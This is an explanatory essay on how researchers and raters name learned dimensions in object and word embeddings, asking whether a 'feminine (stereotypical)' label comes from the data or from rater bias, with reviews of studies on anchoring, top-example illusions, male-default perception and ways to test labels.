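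The difference between 57% and Mahner and colleagues' 81.86% is not good evidence that the experts were better raters. The later set contained many dimensions that hardly any other model shared, and raters found no pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. The two figures also measure different things, since one compares two individuals and the other two majority votes. The experts may have agreed more because they looked more carefully, or because people who work together have picked up the same idea of what counts as "semantic".

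The later study has a better check on its labels, and this check includes the mixed dimensions that the earlier one left out. The researchers used two measures of word meaning and two of appearance: simple image statistics such as brightness and colour, and the first layer of an untrained network. They scored how well each measure picked out the dimensions with a given label, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word meaning picked out the "semantic" and "both" dimensions with scores of 0.79 and 0.82, and appearance did not help. Appearance picked out the "visual" and "both" dimensions with scores of 0.73 and 0.75, while word meaning was at chance.

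The study's main claim, that the dimensions most widely shared across models are conceptual, holds up without any raters. Across all 8,100 dimensions, the more widely a dimension was shared, the better the two measures of word meaning tended to predict it (correlations of 0.62 and 0.68). How well appearance predicted a dimension had about zero correlation with how widely it was shared. The lettuce problem remains, because word meaning can still stand in for colour or shape, but this analysis is much more convincing than a check that drops the mixed dimensions.

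The two papers also group mixed dimensions differently. Mahner and colleagues combine them with visual dimensions when describing VGG-16 as biased towards "visual or mixed" dimensions. The later study combines them with semantic dimensions instead, and "semantic" and "both" together make up 80% of the most widely shared dimensions. A dimension of green plants, for example, could count towards either claim. Each grouping is defensible in its context, but a reader who remembers only that networks are "visual" and their shared dimensions "conceptual" might think the papers disagree more than they do.

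### Touch words for photographs

Neither scheme has a category for touch. Mahner and colleagues give softness as an example of a semantic dimension, because they regard it as something people know about an object, and "stringy" as an example of a visual one. One could as easily call softness visual, because fluffy things look soft, and stringiness semantic, because people know that string is stringy.

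Touch words are much more common in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which applies the same kind of model to 600 close-up photographs of 200 materials. In about 1.87 million trials, workers saw a reference image and chose which of two others was more similar to it. The model learned 36 dimensions, which other people then named from the photographs. The names include "viscous", "spongy", "brittle", "malleable" and "hot", although nobody in the experiment handled the materials.

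The label "viscous" could describe the way thick liquids fold and hold a ridge, which is visible in a photograph. It could also come from recognition, if the viewer sees toothpaste and knows that it is thick, or the viewer may imagine pushing a finger into it. All three would produce the same choices and the same label for ordinary toothpaste. A photograph of a hard plastic copy would separate some of them, because the copy has the same folds but is not a thick liquid. "Hot" is even harder to classify, since temperature is invisible in an ordinary photograph and viewers have to infer it from a glow or from knowing the material. The "hot" dimension clusters with "red", which is consistent with this.

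Two results suggest that people relied heavily on appearance when judging how similar materials were. The similarity of the materials' names, measured with a text embedding, accounted for only 11% of the variance in people's judgements. Images of the same material also varied in how similar they were to each other. The average similarity was 0.97 between two images of brick but only 0.63 between two images of fleece, compared with 0.50 between images of different materials. If people had mainly relied on knowing that fleece is soft, the fleece images should have been more similar, unless many viewers failed to recognise them. These results suggest reading "spongy" as "looks spongy" rather than rejecting the name.

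To see whether the names depended on the observers, the researchers also had a language model identify properties shared by the materials with high weights on each dimension. For dimensions that weren't purely about the image, the results closely matched the observers' names. This is good evidence that the materials are viscous or brittle, but weaker evidence that the workers used those properties to group them, because a language model can identify toothpaste as viscous without any information about why people grouped it with something else.

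The researchers warn against treating the most frequent label as a perfect summary of a dimension. They think this is dangerous only if later studies use the labels and ignore the weights. That seems right, though the labels are much easier to remember than the weights.

### "Tactile" and "visual" words in the brain

Researchers have also given sensory names by hand in studies that use no pictures. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) used a scanner to record the brain activity of seven people as they listened to stories. From the recordings, they found about four dimensions of word meaning that the listeners shared. To interpret these dimensions, they placed 10,470 words along them, used an algorithm to sort the words into 12 clusters, and named each cluster by hand. The cluster they named "tactile" has words like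 "fingers", and the one they named "visual" has words like "yellow". Other names include "numeric", "violent" and "mental".

"Visual" fits "yellow" well. "Tactile" is more debatable for fingers, because they are body parts as well as things people touch with, so "bodily" or "manual" would also fit. The other words in the cluster may well favour "tactile", so this example illustrates the same naming practice without showing that the label is wrong.

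However, the names affect how people read the dimensions. According to RealKM's summary of the study, *Natural speech used to map semantic system of cerebral cortex*, the most important dimension runs from categories about people and social life, such as "emotional" and "communal", to categories about perception, quantity and setting, such as "tactile", "visual" and "numeric". If the "tactile" cluster were called "bodily", the second end would sound less perceptual.

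A later paper, *Linking Neural and Symbolic Representation and Processing of Conceptual Structures*, discusses why a "visual concept" such as "colored" activates the prefrontal cortex as well as areas near the visual cortex. It suggests that the brain stores different parts of a concept in different places, depending on the contexts in which a person learned and used it. That may be true, but activity outside the visual areas is surprising mainly if one expects the brain to process a word about colour in its visual areas. The name of the cluster encourages that expectation.

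## Why do raters reach for a stereotype?

Raters name a dimension by looking at a few items and choosing a word or two, and the label alone doesn't show how they chose it. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked raters to explain their labels. These raters named topics, which are dimensions of words. A program finds words that tend to appear together in a large collection of documents and gives every word a weight in each topic. As with objects, the rater sees only the items with the highest weights.

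### From a few words to a label

Each of 36 raters named five topics. For each topic, they saw the 25 highest-weighted words, in order but without the weights, then wrote a label and their reasons for it. Twelve raters named topics from research papers on language technology, 14 from speeches in the US Senate and ten from programmers' questions about software design. Swapnil Hingmire sorted the reasons for the 180 labels into themes.

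Hingmire and colleagues explain the labels by anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington left office might start from 1776, the year of American independence, and move forward until the date seems plausible. Such people tend to stop too early, so the answer stays close to the starting point. For a topic, the process goes roughly like this:

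1. A few words stand out, mostly because the rater has met them often or recently and they come to mind easily. Psychologists call this availability. Being near the top of the list helps too.
2. The rater thinks of a category that these words seem typical of, a shortcut called representativeness. This category is the anchor.
3. The rater interprets the other words in whatever sense fits the anchor, and sets aside the ones that don't fit.
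4. The rater writes down a label for the result.

One Senate topic began with "freedom", "religious" and "american", and had "cuba" and "cuban" further down. One rater started from the first two words, labeled the topic "Religious Freedom in American Government", and doubted whether Cuba belonged there. Another started from Cuba, added "war" and "freedom", and labeled it "Spanish-American War", but found that the religious words didn't fit.

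The same thing could happen with objects. A rater sees a lipstick and a necklace and thinks of women's things. A teacup, which alone would be seen as crockery, may then look dainty and give the rater another reason to write "feminine".

The raters' reasons show several of these influences. One person labelled a topic "Logical entailment" after its first two words and said of another label, natural language inference (NLI), "I might have gone for NLI if that term appeared at the top." Some raters connected a topic about Russia with the current war in Ukraine, although they had been told the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017. A topic about Zika, abortion and public health got the label "African Aid" from a rater who found its words "all indicative of ongoing African societal and medical issues". The list included "united" and "states" but no African place. It also included "Ebola", so the rater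 had some basis for the association, but chose the label because of it.

Gender can also anchor raters' labels, though other themes in a topic can too. Another Senate topic had "women" as its first word, followed by "rights", "housing", "voting", "discrimination" and, lower down, "black". Six of the 14 raters mentioned women or feminism in their labels. The rest wrote things like "Civil rights" and "equal opportunity".

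A study like this can show that people reason in these ways, which a table of labels can't. It can't show how often they do, and it doesn't establish that the anchors caused the labels. People wrote their reasons alongside their labels, but they may not know why they chose those labels. One person did all the sorting. Hingmire and colleagues never shuffled the words to see whether the labels changed, and on the topic where one rater admitted to following the order, another thought it made little difference. The theory can also fit almost any label after the fact, since one can always call some word the anchor. Hingmire and colleagues sketch a computer simulation that would make firmer predictions, but they say it still needs rigorous testing.

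### What the top items leave out

Raters can adjust a label only in response to items they can see. A rater might drop "feminine" after seeing a trophy or a chandelier further down the column, but won't see either if the display stops after ten objects.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a short display of top examples can be misleading. The last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers. Each position, called a neuron, works like a dimension of an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections and, for each neuron they studied, looked at the ten sentences with the highest weights in each collection. On neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked what songs meant. The top passages from a set of Wikipedia extracts began with dates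 and described events. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one collection could have named the neuron with confidence. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Two annotators from a group of six then judged whether each set of ten sentences had anything in common, without knowing whether it came from the top of a column or from a random draw:

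| Where the ten sentences came from | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the columns, so there was no reason to expect it to mean anything, yet random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble each other, whether or not the direction as a whole represents anything.

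The last row matters for anyone who names dimensions working alone, as Hebart did with the 66 columns of THINGS. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Annotators also ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns found per set, though they didn't all look at the same sets.

These results come from a small sample of an old model, and they probably exaggerate the danger for objects. The method behind the THINGS columns produces few, sparse, non-negative dimensions, whereas nobody designed BERT's neurons to be readable. Even in BERT, some words became steadily more or less common along the same neuron in all four collections, so some directions did have a stable meaning. The dependence on the collection still applies to objects, however. For example, a rater might call a column that encodes "small, shiny and ornate" feminine in a department store, where its top items might be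 lipsticks and necklaces. Hardly any raters would give the same column that label in a cathedral, where the top items might be chalices and candlesticks.

Later work mostly confirms that top items are a poor basis for a name, with some exceptions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one particular next word may escape the illusion, especially if their top examples come from several kinds of text, but it concedes that a neuron might still peak in only one kind. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that appeared in examples from the middle of the range but not in the highest-scoring ones. Top items can therefore hide a bias as well as suggest one that isn't there.

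*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature of a language model responds to several things, its description depends largely on which of them happens to appear among the top examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that researchers can't rely on top examples alone, partly because these show only what accompanies a high weight, not what causes it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes that a good explanation should cover the inputs that don't activate a unit as well as those that do. Even so, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) still describes explaining features from their top images as the existing approach.

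### Why gender comes to mind

A short display makes a wrong name more likely, but it doesn't explain why raters would choose "feminine" rather than "ornate". They may do so because people readily assign gender, even to things that have none.

Wardle, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female*, collected 256 photographs of objects that seem to have a face, such as potatoes and suitcases. They tested 3,815 adults across all their experiments. In the first experiment, 100 people rated each face as male, female or neutral. About half the answers were "neutral", and 81.4% of the rest were "male". When the ratings for each image were averaged, 90% of the images leaned male and 9% leaned female.

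The researchers then checked whether the objects themselves were to blame. In this table, −1 means that everyone answered "female" and +1 that everyone answered "male":

| What people rated | Average rating | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|
| 256 objects with an illusory face | 0.28 | Male |
| 163 names of those objects, without pictures | 0.05 | None |
| 160 similar objects without a face | 0.01 | None |

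When people saw human faces blended equally from a man's and a woman's, they chose "female" in 57.7% of the non-neutral answers, so they weren't simply answering "male" whenever they were unsure. Wardle and colleagues suspect that a face with little detail makes people think of a person, and that people assume a person is male unless something like long hair or eyelashes indicates otherwise.

Other studies have also found that people tend to see illusory faces as male. In *Children perceive illusory faces in objects as male more often than female*, Wardle, Ewing and colleagues found this tendency in 412 people aged 4 to 80. In *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, when patients gave an illusory face a gender, they chose male over 80% of the time, even though they had just seen a female doctor.

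This tendency isn't universal, however. In *Faces on Her and His Mind*, Pavlova, Mayer and colleagues (2016) showed 50 people pictures made of fruit, vegetables and sausages. The more a picture looked like a face, the more often both women and men called it female. The experiment used only 12 pictures and allowed no neutral answer, so it is weaker evidence than the larger one. Still, it suggests that the choice of pictures matters. Gender doesn't always come to mind, either. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, observers gave an age to 99% of the illusory faces they found but a gender to only 20%.

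The second and third rows of the table are the important ones for naming dimensions. Most THINGS objects have no face, and the bias toward "male" disappeared without a face, so the results on illusory faces can't directly explain why someone calls a column of objects feminine or masculine. They support the more general idea that people may treat "male" as the ordinary case and "female" as the one that needs extra features.

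### "People" and "men"

Language shows a similar tilt. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used an embedding of words learned from a collection of more than 630 billion words of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar rows. To compare two rows $a$ and $b$, the researchers calculated

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

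which is the dot product with the lengths of the rows divided out. They compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men, by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. It remained when they removed words like "he" and "man", which writers sometimes use for anyone.

A second result is more directly relevant to labels. Bailey and colleagues studied 145 character traits that three raters had unanimously classed as stereotypically female or male. Words for women were closer to the female-stereotyped traits, such as "compassionate", than to the male-stereotyped ones, such as "brave", by 0.344 standard deviations. Words for men were about equally close to both (a difference of 0.056). The gap for women was barely statistically significant, but the contrast between the two patterns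 was much clearer, and it reappeared with another set of traits and with verbs.

A male default could distort how raters name dimensions. Suppose one column has drills and wrenches at the top and another has lipsticks and hairpins, and that people associate the first with men as strongly as they associate the second with women. If raters treat men as the default people, they see the drills as simply tools that people use and write "tools", but they see the lipsticks as belonging to a particular kind of person and write "feminine". Susan Wardle points to a similar habit in design, where female emojis and Lego figures often differ from male ones by added features, such as bigger lips, according to Science News' *Americans tend to assume imaginary faces are male*.

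No one in these studies was asked to name a learned dimension, so this is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence points against it. The THINGS list has a masculine label as well as a feminine one. The observers of illusory faces gave a gender to only a fifth of them, which fits the hypothesis, but they called 17% of all the faces male and just 3% female. If people left the default unsaid, the genders they did mention should have been mostly female.

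What the male-default hypothesis predicts also depends on how the question is asked. A rater who has to choose between "male", "female" and "neutral" may fall back on "male", while one who can write anything may not mention gender unless the items seem female. A fair test would use pairs of columns in which other people had rated the objects in one column as masculine as the objects in the other were feminine. If raters still wrote "feminine" much more often than "masculine", the male default would be a good explanation.

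### Why raters agree

A stereotype that occurs to one rater may do little harm when many people name the same dimension. One rater labelled the Zika topic "African Aid", but the other 13 didn't mention Africa, so a vote would have removed that label. Voting doesn't help with a stereotype that most raters share.

Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues measured both kinds of bias in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023), though with portraits instead of dimensions. They recruited 98 participants, half of them women, with equal numbers from each of seven ethnic groups. Each participant saw 14 portraits, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex, and guessed the income of the person shown. Participants also rated that person's warmth, competence, status and competitiveness, qualities that psychologists use to describe stereotypes.

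The income guesses rose with perceived status (a correlation of 0.773), competence (0.541) and competitiveness (0.431), but not with warmth. The correlation with status is less impressive than it looks, because status and income are nearly the same thing. The large effect of the pictured person's ethnicity (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) is more telling. This effect varied with the labeller's own ethnicity, but that variation was smaller (0.14). A diverse group of labellers can average out some of the variation, but the larger effect is common to all of them. Haliburton and colleagues therefore warn that recruiting diverse labellers would still leave society's biases in the labels.

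The experiment is weaker evidence about gender. Neither the labeller's sex nor the portrait's had a significant effect on the income guesses, and the portrait's sex affected only warmth. Nobody knew the true incomes, so the researchers couldn't measure how wrong the guesses were. They also caution that they tested only one task, which they chose because it was likely to bring out stereotypes.

Choosing the most common word as the label makes the problem worse, because it favors associations that many people express with the same word. Suppose the top items of a column are small, shiny and ornate, and 40 of 100 raters write "feminine". The other 60 describe how the objects look, but split evenly between "shiny", "ornate", "delicate", "decorative" and "elegant". "Feminine" wins with 40 votes to 12 for each of the other words, even though most raters described appearance. Adding more raters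 would make this result look more reliable without correcting it.

Agreement between raters, meaning the probability that two of them write the same word, is the sum of the squared shares, as with chance agreement in Cohen's kappa. In the example, this is 0.40² + 5 × 0.12², or about 0.23. In a second group, 80% write "feminine" and the rest split evenly among the other five words, which gives 0.80² + 5 × 0.04², or about 0.65. Agreement is nearly three times as high, although both groups looked at the same objects. A researcher who treated agreement as a sign of a good label would trust the second group more, even though the groups differ only in how many raters share the association.

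The illusory faces show that raters can agree closely even when there is no right answer. When Wardle and colleagues split their raters into random halves, the halves' gender ratings correlated at 0.85, and men's and women's ratings correlated at 0.87. The raters were evidently responding to something in the pictures, but an object such as a suitcase has no sex, so no rating of it could be correct. Low agreement can also mislead. Hingmire and colleagues object to judging topics by how far people agree on labels, because a topic containing "logic", "quantum" and "formal" will mean different things to a physicist and a linguist, yet may be perfectly clear to both.

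Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence for a stereotyped label, but the label may still be right. The workers who chose the odd one out largely share a culture with the raters. If the workers paired lipsticks with necklaces because they associate both with women, the column partly encodes that association, and a rater who shares it is well placed to recognise it. Removing "feminine" from the list to avoid a stereotype would then make the description less accurate.

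Some evidence suggests that objects carry gender associations. The object names in Wardle and colleagues' experiment had no overall lean, but individual names varied widely, with some leaning male and others female. Javadi and Wee (2012), in *Cross-Category Adaptation*, showed people a series of objects strongly linked to one gender, such as high heels or electric shavers, and then an ambiguous face. After seeing the objects linked to women, people were more likely to see the face as male. This is a common kind of aftereffect, like seeing a greenish patch after staring at red. It suggests that objects' gender associations can affect perception even when people are judging something else.

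But Javadi and Wee picked objects with especially strong associations, and their participants had to judge a face's gender. Workers doing the odd-one-out task see no mention of gender and don't have to put their reasons into words. A rater looking at lipsticks and necklaces does have to find a word, and "feminine" is quicker to write than "small, shiny things that people wear". So the association could have little effect on the workers' choices and still lead raters to their most common label.

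## How can one tell whether the stereotype is in the dimension or in the rater?

The association with women could have entered the "feminine" column at several points, or a rater could have added it when naming the column. Each possible source predicts something different:

| Source of the stereotype | What one should find if it came from there |
|---|---|
| The people whose choices or texts trained the embedding | Objects that other people consider feminine have high weights, even if they have little else in common |
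| The choice of items | The column changes or disappears when researchers leave out certain items |
| The fitting method | The column breaks up when researchers use another method or more data |
| The raters | Other raters choose other names, and one of those names fits the weights better |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Workers may pair lipsticks with necklaces partly because they think of both as women's things, and a rater may then exaggerate gender's role. It is usually more useful to ask how much of the column gender explains than whether it plays any role.

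If an embedding comes from text, one can look for the association in the text. *Online images amplify gender bias* describes a common way to do this. Researchers see where other words fall between one cluster of words such as "woman", "her" and "girl" and another such as "man", "his" and "boy". The THINGS workers only picked pictures, so for the object columns one has to find out what people associate with the objects.

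The choice of items is easier to examine. *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023) sorted the THINGS objects into 53 categories, each with at least 15 members. One is "women's clothing", which has 20 members, but there is no category for men's clothing. This may be another case of the male default that Bailey and colleagues found in web text, or THINGS may just contain few items that only men wear. Refitting the table without the 20 objects would remove only about 3% of the choices. If the "feminine" column then disappeared, it was mostly about women's clothes.

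One can check the fitting method by fitting the same choices in another way. Mahner and colleagues did this and got 68 columns instead of 66. If one of the 68 has nearly the same weights as the original "feminine" column, the original column doesn't depend on the details of the older method. If the objects in the original column are spread over several new ones, the older method may have merged things that people distinguish.

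Sometimes a gendered word clearly comes from the people writing the labels. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) uses the same 66 columns as E and colleagues, and its supplement labels one of them "construction-related / craftsmanship-related / housework-related". E and colleagues label that column "construction-related or craftsman-related". The numbers are the same in both papers, so "craftsman" came from whoever shortened the label.

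### Comparing the weights with gender ratings

If the column encodes femininity, its weights should correlate with ratings from people who have never seen it. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) provides such ratings for 5,553 English words. On average, about 33 people rated each word on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. The raters came from the University of Glasgow community, 72% of them were women and their mean age was about 22, so they aren't a cross-section of English speakers. Still, their gender ratings correlated at 0.96 with an earlier set on the 336 words shared by both sets.

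These ratings measure what people associate with a word, which can differ from who uses it. *Quantifying the Socio-semantic Representations of Words* (Preininger, Brand and Kříž, 2022) gives the example of "boyfriend", which women might use more often although its meaning is more likely to be associated with men. For 2,700 Czech words, the paper reports the share of answers at each point of the scale as well as the average. The shares are useful because a neutral average can mean either that everyone answered "neutral" or that half the raters chose each end.

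A high correlation between weights and gender ratings isn't enough to justify the label, because feminine-rated objects may share something else. Suppose people also rate how decorative each object is. In an invented example, the weights correlate at 0.60 with femininity and at 0.80 with decorativeness, and the two ratings correlate at 0.70 with each other. The partial correlation measures how closely the weights follow femininity once decorativeness has been taken into account:

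$$r_{wf\cdot d}=\frac{r_{wf}-r_{wd}\,r_{fd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{wd}^2)(1-r_{fd}^2)}}=\frac{0.60-0.80\times0.70}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.49)}}\approx0.09$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $f$ the femininity rating and $d$ the decorativeness rating. If the column encoded only decorativeness, its expected correlation with femininity would still be 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, because decorative things tend to be rated feminine. The observed correlation, 0.60, is hardly more. Decorativeness, however, keeps a partial correlation of about 0.67 after controlling for femininity, so "decorative" is the better name.

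With 1,854 objects, a partial correlation of 0.09 would be about four standard errors from zero. A paper could truthfully report that gender significantly predicts the column beyond decorativeness, even though gender would explain less than 1% of the variance that decorativeness leaves unexplained.

The comparison also depends on how reliable the ratings are. If 30% of the variation in the decorativeness ratings is noise, their correlations shrink to about 0.67 with the weights and 0.59 with femininity, and the partial correlation for femininity rises from 0.09 to 0.35. "Feminine" then looks like a better label only because the decorativeness ratings are noisier. The two sets of ratings therefore need to be about equally reliable.

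Another difficulty is that the Glasgow scale runs from feminine to masculine, while a column of feminine things runs only from zero to feminine. A hammer and a carrot should both have a weight of zero in that column, even though people presumably rate the hammer as masculine and the carrot as neutral. This lowers the correlation even when the label is right. One could treat everything from neutral to masculine as zero, or use separate ratings of femininity and masculinity, which *Stereotypically thinking* analyses for Polish and English nouns.

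Positivity, like decorativeness, is a rival explanation worth testing. Scott and colleagues found that people rated more positive words as more feminine (a correlation of magnitude 0.42). In *Stereotypically thinking*, each extra point of positivity multiplied the odds of rating a neutral word as feminine by 1.50. Raters could therefore mistake a column of pleasant things for a feminine one.

Nobody seems to have published this test for the "feminine" column of THINGS. The closest work is Zheng and colleagues' reconstruction of the older 49 columns from listed properties, but it wasn't designed to measure what gender adds to the other properties. Stoinski and colleagues collected ratings of all 1,854 objects on 11 properties, including preciousness and pleasantness, but not femininity or decorativeness. One could run a partial version of the test by taking gender ratings from the Glasgow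 Norms for the words that also appear in THINGS and testing them against the preciousness and pleasantness ratings. Decorativeness would need new ratings.

### Is it a stereotype?

The Glasgow ratings could support the word "feminine", but they can't support the "(stereotypical)" after it, since an association with women need not be a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked about stereotypes directly. They showed 80 Americans a selection from 80 everyday objects and asked whether each was stereotypically associated with women, men or neither. The question was about what Americans in general believe, not about the participants' own views. Between 11 and 30 people judged each object:

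| Object | Associated with women | Associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Hair dryer | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Oven | 12 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Truck | 0 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Tie | 0 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Knife | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Keyboard | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

More than half of the people asked saw a stereotype in 13 of the 80 objects, and nobody saw one in 18. In a collection of 600 objects, a majority saw a stereotype in 249, including lipsticks and dolls. The share of stereotyped objects evidently depends a lot on which objects one asks about.

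The table includes the knife and the keyboard because an earlier study of image recognition had treated kitchen items as stereotypically female and computer equipment as stereotypically male. Wang and colleagues cite that study as an example of researchers relying on intuitions that other people may not share. A researcher who decides alone that a column is "stereotypical" may be doing the same.

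The people who did see a stereotype gave different reasons. Some said that women are often seen with handbags, which is an observation, while the oven reminded people of the belief that women belong in the kitchen. A column could encode what women wear and carry but not what they supposedly do at home. It would then correlate only modestly with a general gender rating, although "feminine" would be partly right. If the correlation with gender disappears when the 20 items of women's clothing are left out, the column mostly encodes who wears what, and "stereotypical" is the wrong word for it.

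### Looking past the top items

One can find where a label fails by looking at the objects on which the label and the weights disagree. Correlations don't show this because they summarise the whole column.

Mahner and colleagues did something similar when they compared people with the image classifier VGG-16. They paired each human dimension with the network dimension whose weights were most similar. The highest correlation was 0.80, and the other pairs matched less well. For some of the closest pairs, they then selected images that scored high on both dimensions and images that scored high on only one.

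The images that scored high on both dimensions in a pair looked as expected. In the pair related to animals, animals scored highest on both dimensions. But some animals that scored high on the human dimension scored very low on the network's, which also gave high weights to cages, mesh and natural objects that weren't animals. In the pair related to string, the network's dimension included things that weren't string-like. Mahner and colleagues suggest that it may respond to thin, curvy objects. Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unshared, so two dimensions can be strongly correlated and still differ in these ways.

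The network's dimensions had already passed several other checks. Heatmaps showed that the relevant parts of the images drove them. An image generator set to maximise the scores produced pictures that fitted the labels. Changes to colour, shape and background mostly moved the weights in the expected direction. But the generator and the heatmaps start from images that score high, so they were unlikely to reveal a cage that scores high for no obvious reason, or an animal that scores low.

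The same approach would work for the "feminine" column if one had gender ratings. One would list the high-weight objects that people rate as neutral and the low-weight objects that they rate as feminine. If the first list contained chandeliers, trophies and picture frames and the second contained ovens and ironing boards, "decorative" would explain both lists. If neither list had a theme, the disagreements might be noise and the label "feminine" could be kept.

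Some objects are more informative than others. A handbag is associated with women and often decorative, so a high weight fits both "feminine" and "decorative". An oven is associated with women but usually plain, so a high weight would support "feminine". One could also put such objects back into the odd-one-out task. Shown a necklace, a hair dryer and a trophy, workers who think of gender should pair the necklace with the hair dryer, and workers who think of decoration should pair it with the trophy. They might also pair the necklace with the trophy because both are shiny metal, so the test would need many different triplets. Unlike the column of weights, it would test the workers' reasons fairly directly.

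### Repeating the result in other people's brains

Contier and colleagues tested whether the 66 columns produce similar patterns of brain activity in different people. Two women and one man each lay in a scanner and looked at 8,740 photographs, which covered 720 of the 1,854 objects. For each small volume of brain tissue, the researchers fitted a model that predicted activity from a photograph's 66 weights. The model's coefficients show how much the predicted activity rises or falls with each column's weight. To compare two people, the researchers averaged a column's coefficients within each of 16 brain regions and correlated one person's 16 averages with the other's.

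Most columns gave similar patterns in all three people. Contier and colleagues name "feminine (stereotypical)" among those that did not replicate well, along with "hobby-related" and "foot/walking-related". They take the failures as a sign that their method doesn't find a repeatable pattern for just any column. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why these columns failed.

One explanation is that the column is a mixture. Suppose it combines dresses with jewellery, and dresses raise activity in a region that responds to bodies while jewellery lowers it. The model has only one coefficient for both, so the two effects partly cancel. The remaining effect is small, and noise that differs from person to person can easily hide it.

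There may also have been too few relevant pictures. If the scanned objects were a proportional sample of THINGS, about eight of them were women's clothes. With 12 photographs each, that is roughly 93 of more than 8,000 pictures. The column surely covers more than clothes, but a column with few strong examples is hard to map.

The weights for individual pictures were also estimates. The original table has only one weight per object, so Contier and colleagues used the image-and-text network CLIP to predict weights for each photograph. They acknowledge that this may have helped some columns more than others. But the predicted weights improved the brain predictions for all 66 columns, so an uneven benefit is less likely to be the explanation on its own.

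Finally, the three people in the scanner may not have shared the associations of the crowd workers, whose choices produced the weights. Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2026) offer some support for this in *Dynamic Representation of Multidimensional Object Properties in the Human Brain*. They used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from four people who had seen photographs of all 1,854 objects. Signals that peaked about 0.125 seconds after a picture appeared were stable across people, while those that peaked at around 0.3 seconds varied more. The late signals mostly belonged to columns that seemed conceptual. If "feminine" is conceptual, its signal would probably vary across people too.

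Chance is another possible explanation. With only 16 regions, if the true correlation between two people's patterns were 0.5, the observed correlation could easily fall anywhere from about 0 to 0.8, even if the regions were independent of each other.

None of these explanations requires the label to be wrong, and the analysis used only the weights, not the names. "Foot/walking-related" failed too, although its shoes clearly have something to do with feet. According to the supplement, all three failed columns were also among the 30 that best identified members of 50 object categories. The categories include "women's clothing" and "jewelry", though the supplement doesn't say which one "feminine" matched. So the "feminine" column separates some ordinary category of objects from the rest, even though it failed in the analysis of the scanner data.

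Similarly, Teichmann and colleagues found that the magnetic recordings reflected all 66 columns, including the two gendered ones. The three columns with the fewest significant time points were "masculine (stereotypical)", "fire-related" and "yellow", and the researchers left these out of one analysis. A weak signal is evidently little help in judging a name, since "yellow" is about as uncontroversial as a label can be.

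The failure to replicate may be slight evidence against the label, though a successful replication wouldn't have confirmed it either. *A shared neural code for gender across faces, bodies, and objects* reports that activity across much of the visual brain distinguished female from male stimuli, including objects. If the "feminine" column encoded the same thing, one might have expected a more consistent pattern. But that experiment used objects chosen for their gender, whereas Contier and colleagues used a broad sample of everyday things.

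Replicating the column itself would be a more useful way to find out where the stereotype lies. One could collect new odd-one-out choices, perhaps in a country with different ideas about which objects are feminine, and refit the table. The association probably came from the workers if the objects considered feminine in that country rose to the top of the column, and probably didn't if the same small, shiny objects stayed there.

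### Predicting the weights from the label

A good label should let someone who has never seen the column guess which objects have high weights. To test a label, researchers can set aside some objects that the original rater didn't see, give each new group of raters one label, and ask how well it fits each object. They then compare the answers with the real weights.

In an invented example, one group gets "feminine", another gets "decorative", and both answer on a scale from 0 to 10:

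| Object | Real weight | "Feminine" | "Decorative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooch | 1.6 | 9 | 8 |
| Picture frame | 1.1 | 4 | 9 |
| Trophy | 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Hair dryer | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Oven | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrench | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

The answers for "feminine" correlate with the weights at 0.32 and those for "decorative" at 0.90. The brooch and the wrench don't help choose between the labels, because both groups rate them about the same. The difference comes from the picture frame, the trophy and the hair dryer. A real test would need far more than six objects, drawn from all parts of the ranking, and should include many that fit one label but not the other.

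Unlike agreement among raters, this test can expose a stereotype that every rater shares. If all the raters in the "feminine" group confidently give the hair dryer an 8 but its actual weight is low, their agreement makes the label's failure clearer. The test can also show that the stereotype is in the dimension. If hair dryers and ovens turn out to have high weights, "feminine" is the better label, even if it is uncomfortable.

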